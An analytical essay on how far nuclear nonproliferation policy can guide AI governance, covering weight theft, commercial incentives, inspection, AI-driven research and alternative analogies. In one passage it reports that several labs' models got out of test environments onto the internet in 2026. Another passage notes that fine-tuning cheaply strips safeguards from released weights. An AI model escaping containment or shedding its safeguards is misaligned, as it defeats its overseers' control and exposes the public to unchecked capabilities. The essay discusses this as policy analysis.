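Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, but that doesn't make nuclear policy a good guide to the rest of AI. People who use the analogy reason that nuclear weapons and AI are both powerful, dual-use and hard to control, so whatever kept the bomb from spreading should also keep dangerous AI from spreading. Each difference between the two technologies undermines a particular step in that reasoning. Most of the differences make AI harder to control, but a few make it easier, and critics of the analogy tend to overlook those.

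### Weights can be copied

Nuclear controls concentrate on production, because a country that can't get fissile material can't make a bomb. Governments also have to guard the weapons they have made. The American military calls this "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and "under positive control" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

A single security failure does far more damage with AI than with nuclear material. Suppose five labs hold models with the same dangerous capability, and each independently has a one in ten chance per year of letting a copy escape. The chance that all five keep their weights safe for three years is about 21 per cent, and one escaped copy can be duplicated for everyone. Five plutonium stores with the same rate of theft would lose material once or twice on average over those three years, perhaps enough for one bomb each time, and their owners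 could detect the loss by weighing what was left.

Safeguards built into a model are little help once other people have its weights. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that people can cheaply remove these safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own. Gibbons quotes a September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs as saying that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. An agreement on the training of AI models would therefore also need rules on who may store the weights and who may publish them.

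A leak matters less in AI than in nuclear weapons in one respect. According to AI Frontiers, even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a country's position, while an AI model's value depends on how well it performs. A stolen model falls behind as better ones appear, so leaky controls can still preserve a lead, though they can't contain a model that stays dangerous after it is outdated.

### Companies sell the product

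Governments built every nuclear weapon, and the United States lost no sales by keeping its plutonium. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable AI models in 2023 that attributes 51 to companies and two to governments. Gibbons argues that a business that depends on rapid, wide distribution conflicts with surety. If so, we should not expect a lab to guard its best model as an army guards a warhead.

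Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception. In April 2026 the company judged the model too dangerous to release to the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple (*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Mythos had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two. So a company can withhold a product when the danger is specific and easy to demonstrate.

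But Anthropic still had its other models to sell, and by June it was supplying customers with two newer ones, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, until the US government stopped it. Anthropic's annual revenue is above $65 billion, so withholding a model that would have raised sales by a tenth costs it more than $500 million a month. A lab can bear that for a while, but it becomes much harder once a rival is selling something just as good.

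The contrast with nuclear history is smaller than it looks, because governments also spread nuclear technology when it suited them. Under Atoms for Peace, which began in the 1950s, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries to gain influence. According to Asterisk, this sped up the spread of the ability to make bomb fuel.

Private ownership also makes one kind of control easier. A government has authority over the companies on its soil, but no one has that authority over a government that wants a bomb. Washington cut off Fable 5's customers with a single order, but it couldn't have shut down Pakistan's enrichment plant that way. On this basis, Daalder argues that a country which forbids companies to own nuclear weapons shouldn't leave comparably dangerous AI almost unregulated. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda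 (2026) also consider governing AI at home more urgent than international frameworks. That priority seems right, although domestic law doesn't bind developers in other countries.

### Permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology is easier to control than AI because "hard lines" separate its peaceful and military uses. They describe enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium from used fuel as having no peaceful purpose. But an AI model that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

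They are right about AI but oversimplify the nuclear side. France extracts plutonium from used fuel commercially and puts it back into power reactors, and centrifuges serve both civilian and military purposes. According to Vaynman and Volpe, nuclear technology is easier to inspect because few places use it. Nuclear energy supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers notes, while AI is spreading through offices, hospitals and armies.

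An inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about anything except enrichment, but an inspector with full access to a data centre might see customers' private messages, a bank's trading methods and an army's plans. This exposure puts AI in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where governments have rarely reached agreements.

Inspectors could reduce the problem by looking only at the training of very large models, which is much rarer than the use of models and happens in fewer places. Some difficulty would remain, because the same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next.

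### There has been no Hiroshima

Everyone could see in August 1945 what an atomic bomb did. The Foreign Affairs article (summarised by Digi24 and carried at greater length in Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval) argues that AI has had no comparable event to turn fear into political action. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models had got out of test environments and onto the internet. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives, so the article argues that they are unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for lasting oversight.

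This matters to anyone who expects warnings alone to produce an AI version of the nuclear treaties. But it is much less clear that Hiroshima produced those treaties. Stalin responded to the bombing by massively expanding his own bomb project. Talks on the Baruch Plan were already failing in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the bombing. The Washington-Moscow hotline and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests both date from 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, in which neither side used a nuclear weapon.

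Hiroshima showed that the bomb was terrible and that it worked, and a government could draw either lesson. An AI catastrophe might likewise frighten the public while convincing every rival that the technology was worth having. A close call that frightened both the US and Chinese governments might do more to bring AI under control than a disaster would. But both governments would have to recognise it as a close call, and the danger of a model escaping a test environment is easier to dispute than the danger of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

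### AI systems do part of the research

The wartime bomb programmes depended on a few exceptional scientists, and no government could produce more of them in time. AI labs can now use their models to do some of their research, so the number of people willing to do the work may matter less than it did in 1942.

In June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

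Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work for the September figure. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The share of code also overstates the share of research, because deciding what to try and judging the result require little code.

OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

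There is less outside evidence, and it is less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the results they were asked to judge.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes that AI leaves the pattern of earlier technologies when systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight. None of these figures shows that happening, because people still direct and check the work.

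The effect of a protest by researchers depends on whether AI can do its share of the work without them. If it can, and it does 26 per cent of a lab's research, the lab would keep 63 per cent of its output after half the researchers quit, compared with 50 per cent if people did all the research. If AI did 80 per cent of the research, the lab would keep 90 per cent of its output.

Today's systems still need people to work with them, so these numbers overstate how well a lab would cope with a walkout. If every project still needs a person to choose the question and recognise a wrong answer, people who can do that may become harder to replace, even as those who mostly write code become easier to replace. The people who choose questions and catch errors would keep their leverage only until models could do that work too. After that, the lab would mainly need chips, and a walkout would achieve very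 little.

### How AI scores on the conditions for control

The table scores training a new frontier model separately from using a released open-weight model, because the two differ on the six conditions drawn from the historical cases. The scores for AI are judgements, like the earlier ones.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Encryption | Training new frontier models | Released open-weight models |
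|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Until the 1970s | Partly | No | Yes, for chips | No |
| Detectable activity | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Distinguishable uses | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Little use in the economy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agreement on grave harm | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Time for institutions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

Training is rated only "partly" on detection because outsiders can find a large data centre but can't easily tell what it is computing. On agreement, the heads of several labs, more than a thousand of their employees and the director of the CIA have compared AI to nuclear weapons or warned of grave harm. But President Trump has refused to slow down, and many experts dispute how serious the danger is.

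The nuclear analogy misleads about how much time there may be to set up controls. The IAEA was founded 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 13 years after that. At the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, a training run that needs 160,000 chips today could, in two to five years, fit into a building that would go unnoticed in satellite images.

Released models score almost exactly like encryption. Training comes closest to chemical weapons, which governments have controlled fairly well despite the chemical industry's size. Chemical inspectors have an advantage, though, because a shell full of sarin is plainly a weapon. No comparable feature marks a finished AI model as dangerous, so testers have to find out what it can do, including things its developer may not have noticed.

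### A kinder nuclear past than the real one

People who recommend nuclear controls as a model usually start from the fact that few states have nuclear weapons. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a "robust nonproliferation regime" with holding the number to nine. The Foreign Affairs article disputes this, arguing that superpower pressure, or simply the cost, often did more than international institutions to limit the number.

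The article cites South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden and Switzerland, as well as Libya, which gave way to American and British pressure, and Iraq and Syria, whose programmes Israel bombed. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined and could withstand the pressure, and all four got the bomb.

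That list understates what inspectors achieved. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in a 1981 air strike, and Iraq then secretly worked on enrichment. International inspectors dismantled that programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The list also leaves out countries that never started, some of them perhaps because their neighbours had signed the treaty and accepted inspections. The treaty's share of the success is hard to establish, which is a good reason not to assume that a copy would work for AI.

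The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is even weaker evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, American planners prepared to invade the island without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

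The 81 years without a nuclear war are too short a record to show whether the system was safe or the world was lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for the whole period. Even at 2 per cent a year, the chance would have been nearly 20 per cent.

The nuclear record is also still unfinished. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects a more dangerous era unless governments agree on new restraints, since the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals. Great Decisions (2026), an annual foreign policy briefing, raises the possibility of a new round of proliferation.

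Nuclear weapons are also just one technology, and experts have generalized from too few cases before. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted building a bomb once it had the physical ability. Asterisk points out that only three countries had the bomb at the time, and that pessimists like Healey took the barriers to be technological when they were largely political. Many countries able to build a bomb have since chosen not to. Treating today's nine nuclear states as proof that dangerous technologies can be contained means making the opposite prediction from equally narrow evidence.

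People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI misread a different part of the history. They treat the wartime race as a success to repeat, although the German programme that many Manhattan Project scientists feared was barely running. Albert Einstein signed Szilard's warning to Roosevelt about a possible German bomb, and Gibbons recalls that he later called signing it his biggest regret.

### A defence of the comparison

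In her review of 43 works, Hatz doesn't deny these differences but argues that they are no reason to drop the comparison, because researchers use it for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. They use it to find concepts for describing rivalry between states, to warn about what has failed before, and to make bolder proposals respectable.

Her clearest example of a borrowed concept is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from mutual assured destruction. In the nuclear version, neither superpower attacks, because the other could still destroy it in return. In the AI version, no country tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, because they could sabotage its data centres first.

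Whether the threat of sabotage can offer the same reassurance as nuclear deterrence depends on facts about AI. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, when the victim knows it has been hit. Sabotage has to work beforehand, so a rival must find the right data centre and know what is being trained there. Both are difficult, as the problems of verification show.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows from Cold War game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Chicken, each side wants the other to swerve, but crashing is worse than being the one who swerves. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better, because nothing about AI is stable enough for rivals to settle into mutual restraint.

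Which game governments are playing depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose a government counts falling behind as a loss of 10 and a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If its rival races, racing too makes sense as long as doing so adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the added risk is below 10 points, the government faces a Prisoner's Dilemma (provided it would also race against a rival that had stopped), and if it is above 10, a game of Chicken. Cold War theory makes the disagreement precise but doesn't provide an estimate of the added risk. Hatz is therefore right that concepts can be applied to a new case without close similarity to the old one, but the conclusions that people attached to them in the Cold War can't be.

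A historical case must resemble the present more closely than she allows if it is to serve as a warning. The failure of a plan in 1946 bodes badly for a similar plan today only if the reasons for that failure still apply. They do in one of her examples. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and argue that rivals will reject any AI plan that does the same. When Amodei proposed slowing down while denying chips to China, a Chinese state newspaper objected on those grounds.

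Ord's warning that AI labs shouldn't rely on secrecy to protect time for safety work may be right, but facts about AI support it better than nuclear history does. Rivals can act on an AI idea within months, whereas the American nuclear lead lasted long after the bomb's secrets got out.

Of the analogy's uses, bringing bolder options into discussion requires the least similarity between nuclear technology and AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that serious officials once proposed handing a decisive technology to an international body, which makes it easier to discuss something similar for chips. But the same history also makes bold ideas that would speed AI up seem more respectable, including the American commission's proposal for a programme to race for advanced AI. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's security centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack can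 revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst moments.

Hatz's sample also limits what she can show. She included only works that draw on the nuclear case in some depth and make recommendations for AI, so most of these writers had already found the comparison useful. She documents how researchers use the analogy but doesn't measure whether it improved the policies they proposed. Her sample also excludes politicians and executives, who use the analogy more loosely. Her strongest point is that they will keep using it anyway, so someone should check their claims against the history.

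### What other comparisons capture and miss

Researchers at Cambridge have listed 55 analogies for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero. Electricity is among the most popular because, like AI, it is useful almost everywhere. Governments regulate electricity by use, with rules for wiring, appliances and power stations, without asking whether it is peaceful. AI Frontiers proposes a similar approach for AI and names the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models.

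A hosted AI model resembles mains power in that the supplier can meter it and cut off a customer. But electricity spread slowly enough for regulation to keep up. American cities got their first power stations in the early 1880s, and by 1920 electricity drove only about half of the country's factory machinery. A power station also can't be copied the way an AI model can. Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, prefers the nuclear comparison to electrification because it draws attention to systemic risk and the need for coordination, which people easily miss when they think of AI as the new electricity.

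The internet is a better guide than nuclear technology to how fast AI can spread. Software and information move across borders at almost no cost, private companies run most of the services, and no single government is in charge. Makrehchi sees AI as the successor to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, and finds that in each case access spread widely while production stayed with a few large firms. Frontier AI fits this pattern well, with a handful of labs and hundreds of millions of users. The internet is a much less helpful guide to catastrophe, because societies had years to adjust to most of its harms and could correct mistakes as they went.

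When a technology can't be contained, governments can still try to regulate behaviour, as they have in cyberspace and on the high seas. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. They also cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which navies gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could give similar notice of large training runs. But they may not keep such promises, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge. These agreements also bind only the governments that make them, so they don't help against a criminal with a downloaded model.

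Encryption closely matches released models in the table because both are software that anyone can copy, with legitimate users everywhere. The American experience with export rules for encryption is therefore a good guide to what would happen if a government tried to recall an open-weight model, but a poor guide to new models. One programmer could write PGP, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Strong encryption also stays useful for decades, so people abroad needed to get it only once. A developer who wants to stay near the frontier of AI has to keep training new models, and needs more chips each time.
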